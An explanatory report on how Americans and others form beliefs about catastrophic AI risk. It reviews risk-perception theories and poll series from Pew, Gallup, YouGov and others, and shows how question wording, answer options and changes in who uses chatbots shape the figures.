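# How the public forms beliefs about catastrophic AI risk, and what the history of GM food and nanotechnology suggests will follow

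## How people come to see a new technology as dangerous: the main theories

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. For a long time, the idea was discussed mainly by a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists. Now large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that AI may threaten humanity. Few of them have studied the arguments, which concern questions such as how a machine acquires goals and whether its makers could correct them, so most must have come to the belief some other way. The obvious possible sources are public warnings by experts and celebrities, films and novels about hostile machines, signals from political parties, and people's own use of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

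Where a belief comes from affects whether it will last. People who have worked through an argument tend to keep its conclusion until they find a better argument, while those who trusted a scientist or party leader may drop the belief when that person does, or when two people they trust start to disagree. Taking a belief on trust can still be reasonable, as it is for most people who accept that smoking causes cancer. Many poll respondents may have had no belief at all until the pollster asked. Poll questions usually name the danger, so they measure *prompted concern*, the worry people report when someone else raises the subject. Politicians deciding whether to regulate AI companies will care at least as much about *salience*, meaning how much an issue matters to people unprompted, for instance when they vote.

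Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have studied such questions since the 1960s, mostly using nuclear power, chemicals and ordinary party politics as cases. Several of their theories can be true at once, but they make different predictions about who will worry and when that worry will rise or fall.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and feeling

Technical analysts usually define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths counts the same as one certain death. Ordinary people judge risks differently. In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began asking people to rate many hazards on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and statistical analysis reduced them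 to two main dimensions. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) presented these to a general scientific audience. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it seems new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its harm. Dread matters more for policy, because the more people dread a hazard, the more strictly they want government to control it. Researchers call this approach the psychometric model, and a danger near the top of the dread scale a *dread risk*.

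An AI catastrophe, as people who warn about it describe it, sits close to the extreme on both dimensions. Nobody would choose it, everyone would suffer it together, and nobody has ever seen one. If the model is right, a bare description is enough to frighten people, which would be enough to explain the high concern they report when asked. The model is much worse at explaining timing, since the imagined catastrophe had the same qualities ten years ago, when hardly anyone outside the field talked about it. People's reactions should also depend on which picture of AI comes to mind. A program that helps with a tax form is voluntary, visible and soon familiar, so it should score low on all the qualities that make human extinction so alarming.

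One theory is that people judge a technology's dangers by how they feel about it. If risk and benefit are related at all, riskier things should be more useful, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet the more useful something seems to people, the safer it seems. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people base both judgements on a general sense of liking or disliking, and called this shortcut the *affect heuristic*.

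"The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits" (2000) reports two tests of the theory that people judge a technology's risks and benefits from their overall feeling about it. In the first, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars and pesticides, and half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each answer. Time pressure leaves less room for analysis, and the hurried students' ratings of risk and benefit were somewhat more strongly opposed (an average correlation of −0.45 within each person's answers, against −0.33), though the difference only approached statistical significance. In the second, students at the University of Oregon read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After a passage on the good safety record of nuclear power, the average rating of its risk fell from 7.48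 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average rating of its benefits, which the passage left out, rose from 5.25 to 6.02. Across all the passages, the intended rating moved in the intended direction in only half of cases, and in 45% of those the other rating moved in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The link between perceived risk and benefit held up, with one exception: telling people that a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. They also point out that neither experiment shows that feeling links the two judgements, since reasoning could produce the same pattern. Either way, someone who finds a chatbot useful is likely to rate the chance of an AI catastrophe lower, even though the usual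 argument for existential risk is that the most capable systems, which would also be the most useful, are the most dangerous.

### How alarm spreads, and how it fails to

Individual psychology leaves much unexplained about which dangers become public causes. Radon gas in houses is a well-documented hazard that most people ignore. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania probably killed nobody, yet it brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and hardened opposition to nuclear power. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain such mismatches with an idea from communications engineering. An event or a report gives off signals, which pass through "amplification stations" such as scientists, government agencies, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station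 selects some signals, drops others, adds an interpretation and passes the result on. People then respond, for example by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and their response also becomes news. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French rivals at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, from all producers, then dropped by more than a quarter.

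Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that make amplification more likely: its volume, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and the images its words evoke. Balanced coverage may not calm people, because reassurance seems to affect them less than alarm does. Disputes among experts tend to increase worry about a danger people already fear, because people take the disputes as a sign that nobody understands it. An event can also have effects far beyond its direct harm because of what Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train wreck that kills many people causes little wider disturbance because people understand trains, but a small accident in a reactor or genetics laboratory suggests that worse may follow. Their examples of high-signal events include an official resigning on grounds of conscience, which people may take as evidence that managers are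 hiding something.

On this view, concern about AI should track the amount and drama of coverage more closely than it tracks the technology, and a minor incident or a resignation in protest could raise concern more than a technical report. But the framework can explain almost any outcome, because a rise in concern after an event can be put down to amplification and the lack of a rise to muffling. Kasperson and colleagues called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict particular public reactions. It can be tested only if someone says beforehand which events should raise concern and by roughly how much.

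### Opinions made on the spot and opinions taken from leaders

All these theories assume that people's answers to pollsters reflect real states of mind. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse gave reasons to doubt this. He had answers from the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960 to questions such as whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and many went back and forth. If they had been changing their minds gradually, their 1960 answers would have resembled their 1958 answers more than their 1956 ones, but they resembled both about equally. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and that the rest had no settled view and made up answers on the spot, more or less at random. He called these answers *non-attitudes*. Critics, notably Christopher Achen in 1975, attributed much of the inconsistency to vague questions. Still, people do answer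 questions on subjects they barely know. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) reports that 90% of a sample of Americans had an opinion on whether the risks of nanotechnology outweighed its benefits, although some 80% had heard little or nothing about it.

Non-attitudes are hard to spot in ordinary polls. If many people answer at random, their errors cancel out and the national percentage can look steady from year to year. To find non-attitudes, researchers have to interview the same people again, or change a question's wording and see whether the answers change.

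John Zaller, another American political scientist, took a middle position in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people hold many half-consistent considerations and build an opinion from them when somebody asks. His receive-accept-sample model has three steps. The more closely people follow politics, the more political messages they receive. They accept most of these messages, and resist one that clashes with their existing leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash. When a pollster calls, they sample the considerations that come to mind first, usually recent ones, and give an answer that roughly averages them. Since most political messages start with politicians, commentators and prominent experts, mass opinion largely follows what these people say. A signal from them that others use as a shortcut to an opinion is called an *elite cue*.

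If people take their opinions from party leaders, supporters of both parties should think alike while their leaders say similar things. Once the leaders split, a party gap should open, and it should be widest among the people who follow politics most closely, because they hear what the leaders say and know which party each belongs to. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) reports a 2008 survey of American registered voters that shows this pattern on subjects from the Iraq war to handguns. The best-informed voters also held combinations of opinions with no obvious logical connection. Among the top quarter in political knowledge, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of the rest. It is hard to see why a view on taxes should settle a view on abortion, unless people take both from the same leaders.

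Twenty years after the book, though, Zaller thought he had overstated the power of leaders. They find some attitudes hard to shift, such as fear of communism or hatred of taxes, and politicians often guess what voters will want and say that. A cue may then be the result of public opinion as much as its cause. A politician who warns of an AI catastrophe, for example, may be following a fear the public already had. Zaller also takes seriously the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters readily adopt their party's position on an issue and then give it little weight in choosing a candidate. If a party gap on AI risk does appear, it might therefore have little effect on votes.

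### Values as a filter

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his collaborators argue that people divide over risk because of their values. They use the term *cultural cognition* for the tendency to accept or reject claims about risk according to how one's social group thinks society should be run. It arises because people find it easier to believe that conduct they admire is safe and conduct they find distasteful is dangerous than the reverse. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) places people on two scales, one from individualist to communitarian and the other from hierarchical to egalitarian. Individualists tend to play down environmental and technological dangers, because admitting them would justify restrictions on markets. People with hierarchical values do the same, because talk of such dangers sounds to them like an attack on those in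 charge. Egalitarians and communitarians, who are more suspicious of business, find the same claims easy to believe.

According to cultural cognition theory, a balanced account drives groups further apart because each group takes from it the parts that suit it. Both this theory and cue theory can explain a public divided on roughly left-right lines, so they are easy to confuse in a poll. Under cue theory, the division begins only after leaders disagree, whereas cultural cognition can divide people who have simply read the same neutral article.

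The side that would fear AI is less clear than it was for nuclear power. Egalitarians are likely to worry about powerful companies escaping control, but a threat to order and human authority might alarm people with hierarchical values. The theory supports a firm forecast only after AI has acquired a social meaning, for example as a symbol of corporate greed or national strength.

### Getting used to it, and losing interest

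Supporters of new technologies have often hoped that opposition will fade as people learn more. This idea, the *familiarity hypothesis*, rests mostly on surveys in which the people who know most about a technology also like it most. Applied to AI, it implies that chatbot users should worry less than non-users, and that concern should fall as use spreads. Kahan and colleagues object that early learners are unusual. Whatever led them to learn about a technology before everyone else, perhaps an enthusiasm for gadgets or business, may also have led them to approve of it, so the rest of the public will not necessarily follow. Experience can also increase concern, as Kasperson and colleagues observe, since it reassures people about driving but alarms them about floods. A chatbot that writes a competent legal letter could reassure or alarm its user, depending on whether the user thinks of the help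 or of what the next version might be able to do.

Worry can also fade without anyone being reassured. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*, which begins when specialists know about a problem and the public does not. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that something can be done. Over time, people realise what a solution would cost, including the cost to themselves. Some become discouraged, others bored, and a newer issue takes over. The problem then gets only occasional attention for a long time, although agencies and programmes founded during the alarm often survive. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to the cycle, concludes that attention seldom stays on an issue long enough to force effective change, even when the problem is crucial.

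Downs thought public attention was most likely to fade from problems that do not trouble most people day to day, that arise from arrangements which benefit many people or a powerful few, and that lack lasting excitement. Existential risk from AI meets the first two conditions, but it may not meet the third, because AI keeps producing news. Downs's cycle also describes attention more than belief, so many people could keep sincerely telling pollsters that AI could end humanity long after they had stopped thinking about it between polls.

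### What each kind of study can show

A single survey shows how common a belief is and who holds it, but it is poor evidence of why people hold it. If chatbot users are calmer about AI than non-users, using chatbots may have calmed them, calmer people may have been more willing to start using them, or a factor such as age or income may explain both. Asking the same question in the same words at several dates (a *repeated question series*) shows whether beliefs have changed, but doesn't establish the cause.

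A randomised survey experiment tests causes directly. A computer randomly assigns people to read different texts, such as a warning or a neutral passage, and everyone then answers the same questions. Because chance alone decided who read what, any difference in the answers beyond ordinary random variation must come from the text. Kahan and colleagues used this method when they gave some Americans balanced information about nanotechnology and others none. They avoided asking the same people before and after, because respondents who have just read something may shift their answers to look open-minded. That objection applies to the Oregon experiment on nuclear power, which asked the same students twice. Survey experiments are weak on realism, because people read one message with unusual attention, usually see no rival message, and answer a few minutes later. The results can show that a message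 is able to change minds, but not that it changed opinion across a country.

Researchers study the effect of real events by comparing opinion before and after. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compares a small survey taken just before the Soviet reactor accident of April 1986 with another taken just after. Dread of nuclear power rose, as Slovic's model would suggest. Perceived knowledge also rose, but perceived severity, surprisingly, fell. This method includes the effects of news coverage and conversation, which experiments leave out. But anything else that happened in the same weeks might have caused the change, and a survey taken soon afterwards cannot show whether the change lasted. The method is most convincing when the two surveys are close together and there is a comparison group that the event did not reach.

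The theories make different enough predictions about AI for studies of these kinds to separate at least some of them:

| Theory | What should happen with AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychometric model | Descriptions of an uncontrollable catastrophe cause high concern, even among people who know little | Such descriptions worry people no more than accounts of everyday AI faults |
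| Affect heuristic | People who see large benefits see less danger, and news about one changes their view of the other | Judgements of benefit and danger move independently |
| Social amplification | Concern rises with heavy, dramatic coverage and with public disputes among experts | Concern stays flat through a long burst of alarming coverage |
| Elite cues | The parties differ little until their leaders disagree; then a gap opens, widest among people who follow politics | Leaders disagree openly for a long time and their voters do not |
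| Cultural cognition | Balanced information divides people by their values, even without party cues | Balanced information moves people of all values the same way |
| Familiarity hypothesis | Chatbot users worry less, and concern falls as use spreads | People who take up chatbots stay as worried as they were |
| Issue-attention cycle | Salience peaks, then fades once the costs of action become plain | Salience stays high for years after the costs are known |
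| Non-attitudes | Answers change with the wording, and the same person answers differently months later | The same people give consistent answers over time and across wordings |

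## Repeated surveys: how concern about AI has moved

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI year after year. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on American and European opinion and lists the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in that research.

Three series of American surveys are long enough to show a trend, and their results differ. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, found that concern jumped in 2023 and has stayed level since. YouGov, a British polling firm, asked the only question of the three that mentions catastrophe, and found that fear of extinction fell after 2023 and recovered in 2025. Gallup's surveys with Bentley University in Massachusetts found that attitudes softened for two years and then became harsher in 2026.

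### Concern in general

Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It surveys a standing panel that it recruited at random, mostly by mail. The figures below are for people who were more concerned than excited, and come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The latest survey, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults.

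| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the national rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was becoming widely known. The 2021 figure is a slightly uncertain baseline because Pew opened with a short definition that year and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

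The national figure has been level since 2023, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults were by far the least worried group in 2023, and they are now more worried than the 50 to 64 group. The share of young adults who are more excited than concerned has dropped from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share choosing more harm was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In 2026, 52% chose equal amounts and 9% chose more good. The 2026 survey was conducted in May with 3,270 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share choosing more harm was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In 2025, the share was above its 2023 level among young adults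 but below it among adults overall.

Worry about jobs may explain part of this. The share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Pew asked about the next twenty years and found a rise from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Neither pollster can show that fear for jobs made people more negative about AI in general, but the two rose together. Neither pollster's general question asked about extinction.

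Gallup's results do not fit the familiarity hypothesis well. About 70% of Americans now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Attitudes improved for a while as self-reported knowledge grew, but they worsened in 2026 even though that knowledge was still growing.

### Fear of extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In the first survey, of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you*, 2023). The combined share was 43% in November 2023 (1,989 adults), 36% in December 2024, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (1,112 adult citizens; YouGov, 2025).

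The fall of ten points between April 2023 and December 2024 is too big to be sampling error. The recovery is less certain. A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of roughly four points. If both polls were about that size, the margin on the difference between them is nearly six points, about as large as the rise from March to June. A second YouGov question makes it more likely that the recovery was real. The share of Americans expecting AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. It has since levelled off. In the spring of 2026, YouGov (2026) found 46% expecting negative effects, and the share expecting positive ones had edged up from 26% to 31%.

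When YouGov repeated the extinction question in September 2026, it found a split between liberals and conservatives that a single national percentage would hide. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports concern among 61% of liberals, up from 42% in 2023, and among 44% of conservatives, compared with 45% in 2023.

### Why the series disagree

The three pollsters showed different trends in 2025. Gallup's harm figure was nine points lower than in 2023, Pew's measure of concern was flat, and YouGov's negative figure had risen 13 points in six months.

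Much of the disagreement between polls comes from the answer options. Many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, including 37% in Pew's last survey and 52% in Gallup's. In Quinnipiac University's telephone poll of March 2026, nearly everyone chose a side, with 55% expecting more harm from AI and 34% more good. Gallup's figures two months later were 39% and 9%. Roser compares these two polls with three others and finds more negative than positive answers in all five, so the negative lean is well supported, though its size depends on the pollster. A large middle group also makes results fluctuate more from one survey to the next, because people with mixed feelings can move in and out of the "harm" column without changing their minds much.

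The tense of a survey question also matters. Gallup asks what AI does now, while YouGov asks what effects it will have, and someone who finds today's chatbots harmless may still fear future ones.

The panels also differ. YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and weights the answers to match the adult population. Roser left such polls out of his comparison because they can go badly wrong. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its random panel, it found 3%. Some people on opt-in panels answer carelessly or as a joke, which inflates the figure for any rare or extreme belief, and the belief that AI will end humanity could well be one. The level of YouGov's extinction figures is therefore less trustworthy than their trend, because these respondents should distort each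 wave by about the same amount.

The most important distinction is between unease about AI and fear of extinction. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65. Pew's survey that year found the opposite age pattern, with 42% of under-30s more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 61% of people over 65. Panel quality may explain part of the reversal, but the two questions seem to measure different attitudes, so a rise in Pew's number is weak evidence that more people fear a catastrophe.

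Survey answers also depend on how a question describes AI. Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, estimated in April 2023 that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI. A Monmouth University poll three months earlier had put that figure at 9%. Rethink Priorities (2023) suspected that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can think for themselves had made people think of hostile machines, though the two polls also offered different sets of answers. In more recent surveys, answers vary with the subject of the question. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% of Americans agreed that the use of AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about AI's impact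 on the United States over ten years, 17% expected it to be positive and 42% negative. In the same survey, 57% expected good effects on medical research.

Questions about extinction are just as sensitive to wording. The highest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, in which 73% said they were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reads this as most Americans believing that there is such a risk, but people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely. Saying that an unspecified future system could potentially threaten survival is also a much weaker claim than saying that AI will cause the end of the human race. The softer wording and fifteen months of news must each explain some of the gap between 73% and YouGov's 43% in June 2025, but the two polls alone cannot show how much.

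### April 2023: one month, several answers

The effect of question wording is easiest to see in surveys taken within a single month, when opinion had little time to change. At the end of March 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Within a few weeks, YouGov ran two polls on AI and extinction, and Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 people through Prolific, an online pool of volunteers, and adjusted the results to match the population.

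| Question | Pollster | Result | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat concerned | A mixture of how likely, how terrible and how upsetting the idea seems |
| How likely is AI to end the human race? | YouGov | 44% very or somewhat likely | Probability, with no time limit |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% at least moderately likely | Probability within a lifetime |
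| How likely is it within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% at least moderately likely | Probability of a danger close at hand |
| Which one cause of extinction is most likely? | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI | Rank among five named dangers |
| How much do you worry in daily life about AI's negative effects? | Rethink Priorities | 28% a fair amount or more | Everyday worry, about any kind of harm |

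These answers need not contradict each other. Someone might think AI has perhaps a one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity some day, but consider nuclear war a greater danger. That person can honestly say they are concerned, call the outcome "somewhat likely", doubt that it will happen within ten years, and pick nuclear war as the most likely cause. The drop from 44% to 22% is probably due partly to the answer scale as well as the deadline, since Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" to people who saw only a small chance. The 4% is compatible with widespread fear because a question that allows one choice doesn't record people's second and third choices.

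To check whether people were hiding their views for fear of seeming unhinged or naive, Rethink Priorities also asked them what share of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have understated their own belief, or people may just overestimate how alarmed others are.

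YouGov's second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, was partly a response to criticism of the first. In the first, YouGov had asked about extinction after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have primed people to say yes. In the second, it moved that question later, began with extinction in general, and listed eight other possible causes alongside AI. It did not ask the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. The result was again 46%, so the question order and the earlier mention of risk made no visible difference here.

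The same poll tested three descriptions of the proposed pause on people chosen at random. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it described the letter, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. Rethink Priorities, which let people say they were neutral, found 51% in favour and 20% neutral. The neutral option may not fully explain the lower support, because Rethink Priorities also toned down the description of the letter. Still, the answer options seem to have affected the results at least as much as the arguments did.

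### What made-up answers would look like

In some ways these results look like Converse's non-attitudes. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, fewer than the 46% concerned about AI as the cause and the 66% concerned about nuclear weapons. Yet anyone who fears extinction by AI has reason to fear extinction in general. YouGov attributed the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than the general case that includes it. A quarter of respondents were also at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and probably few of them had thought much about it before the poll.

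In early 2026 YouGov asked the question without mentioning AI. *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, close to the 43% who had said so about AI the previous June. Perhaps most people had AI in mind. The phrase "the end of the human race" may also bring out a certain amount of concern whatever cause the pollster names.

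A national figure can stay steady even if many people's answers change. Suppose that out of every 100 Americans, 20 firmly fear extinction by AI, 28 firmly do not, and 52 answer at random, with even odds of saying they are concerned. Every poll would then find about 46% concerned. If a pollster asked the same people again, the 20 with firm views and about 13 of the other 26 who had said they were concerned would repeat their answer, or about 72% of the original 46. If everyone had settled opinions, that share would be close to 100%.

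Studies of this kind now exist for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026, and 1,241 of them had also taken part in its survey that February and March. Comparing each person's answers in the two surveys would give an estimate of how many Americans have a settled view of AI, but the totals Annenberg has published don't allow that comparison.

Still, random answering alone cannot explain a 30-point gap between young and old, or a 19-point rise among liberals while conservatives held steady. The age gap is evidence of a real difference in outlook, although not necessarily one about AI. YouGov found age gaps of about the same size for asteroids, aliens and climate change, and none for nuclear weapons or world war. Young adults were also more than twice as likely as the over-65s to think humanity might well end within ten years. Much of their fear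 of AI in 2023 may have been part of a generally gloomier view of the future.

### How much it matters to people

Ranking questions come closer to measuring salience, because people have to choose AI over other risks. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to name up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% and an asteroid 22%. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%. Two months earlier, 43% of YouGov respondents had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The 16% isn't comparable with the 4% from April 2023, because the earlier question allowed only one choice.

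Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about AI. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 16% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about fake video and audio, 50% about growing dependence on technology, and 49% about a loss of human creativity and drive. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, who drew a similar conclusion from the September 2026 poll that produced the 73%. He said Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

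Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top issues. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. By subtraction, about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. This suggests that roughly two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI in their top two had some other reason, although figures this small are sensitive to rounding.

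Saying that voters "don't care" is too strong, because they could choose only two issues from all of politics, and someone who expects an AI catastrophe in eighty years can sensibly vote on the cost of living. An open-ended question, in which people name the country's main problem without seeing a list, is a stricter test of salience because nothing reminds them of AI.

How much an issue matters to voters can change quickly. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compares AI with abortion. He says most Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but polls gave little sign of how badly ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI matter to voters in the same way. If they are right, today's 6% is a poor guide to how people would vote after a serious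 accident.

### Other countries, and the experts

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), which draws on a 32-country survey, finds that 35% of Americans think AI currently has a negative effect on society and 10% a positive one, while most see a mixture. Americans were more likely than people in any other country surveyed to expect AI to damage their country's economy. Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons are all more nervous and less excited about AI than people elsewhere.

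British opinion seems to have moved in the same direction as American opinion. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* cites a British survey in which the share who believed AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose five points between July 2022 and August 2023. In 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern had grown again.

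*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled for a study released in September 2026, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In 25 countries, a majority of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Where few people have heard of AI, those who have are probably richer and better educated than their neighbours, which may skew this result upward. Dreksler and colleagues had already found in their review that Chinese and Indian respondents were often more optimistic than Americans and Britons, and they warned that there had been very little polling in poorer countries.

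Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, also reports that in the Gallup study, wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". This pattern cannot refute the familiarity hypothesis, which predicts that heavy users will be calmer, because the hypothesis is about individuals and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including how much their people trust institutions and how much they stand to gain from growth. These surveys also measure general hopes and fears, so they cannot show whether Indians or Nigerians worry less than Americans about extinction.

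Experts are far more positive about AI than the American public is. When Pew put its question to about a thousand American AI specialists in 2024, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public that year. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more hopeful about it overall, yet more worried about certain risks. But ordinary Americans cannot have taken their general mood from the typical expert. If experts did shape it, they were probably the atypical ones who issued public warnings.

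## Users and non-users of chatbots: what surveys show about direct experience

About half of American adults now use chatbots, so many people can judge AI partly from their own experience. It is unclear whether that experience calms or alarms them. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, people who had never used AI seemed gloomier, with about 60% expecting it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 26% of regular users.

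Both results can be right, because one poll was about extinction and the other was about AI's effects in general. The mix of people who use AI has also changed since 2023, and that alone can reverse a gap between users and non-users.

### Being worried and being negative

A single survey can show that people who know more about AI are both more worried and more positive about it. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 American adults and asked how much they felt they knew about AI.

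| Answer | Know a great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| No opinion on harm or good | 5% | 8% | 13% | 17% |

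People who said they knew a great deal were the most likely to be very concerned, but they were also far more excited than people who said they knew hardly anything. With about 200 people in the first group and about 265 in the second, the gaps in concern and excitement are unlikely to be due to chance, but the seven-point gap in the share expecting more harm could be. None of these questions mentioned extinction.

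Other data show no link between knowledge and worry. In *What concerns people about AI*, Travis M. describes an October 2025 study for the website Clearer Thinking, in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible harms, from deepfakes to superintelligence. The correlation between their average concern and their self-rated knowledge was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Only ten participants called themselves experts, so the study could have missed a difference at the top of the scale. Averaging over 16 harms would also hide any tendency for knowledgeable people to worry more about some harms and less about others.

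### Who takes up chatbots

Part of the 26-point gap between frequent AI users and non-users in YouGov's April 2023 poll probably reflects who chose to use AI. People who never used AI were also less concerned about some of the other ways humanity might end. Chatbots are unlikely to have caused that difference, so frequent users were probably more anxious to begin with, at least about some dangers. Age is part of the reason, since young adults used AI more and were twice as likely as the over-65s to fear extinction from it. Age alone would have produced a gap of about 30 points if every frequent user had been under 30 and every non-user over 65. The real groups must have been much more mixed, so age cannot explain the whole gap.

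A change in who uses chatbots can reverse the gap in worry between users and non-users without anyone changing their mind. Imagine 100 people, 50 of whom are worried about AI. At first only 20 use chatbots, mostly enthusiasts who read a lot about AI, including the warnings, and 14 of them are worried. Over the next three years another 30 people start, mostly because their employers provide a chatbot. Only 4 of these 30 are worried, because most worried non-users prefer to stay away. The worried share of users falls from 70% to 36%, while the worried share of non-users rises from 45% to 64%.

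| | Worried users | Worried non-users |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 14 of 20 (70%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| Three years later | 18 of 50 (36%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

None of the 100 people has changed their mind, but a pollster comparing the two years might conclude that chatbots had calmed their users and that everyone else had become more frightened.

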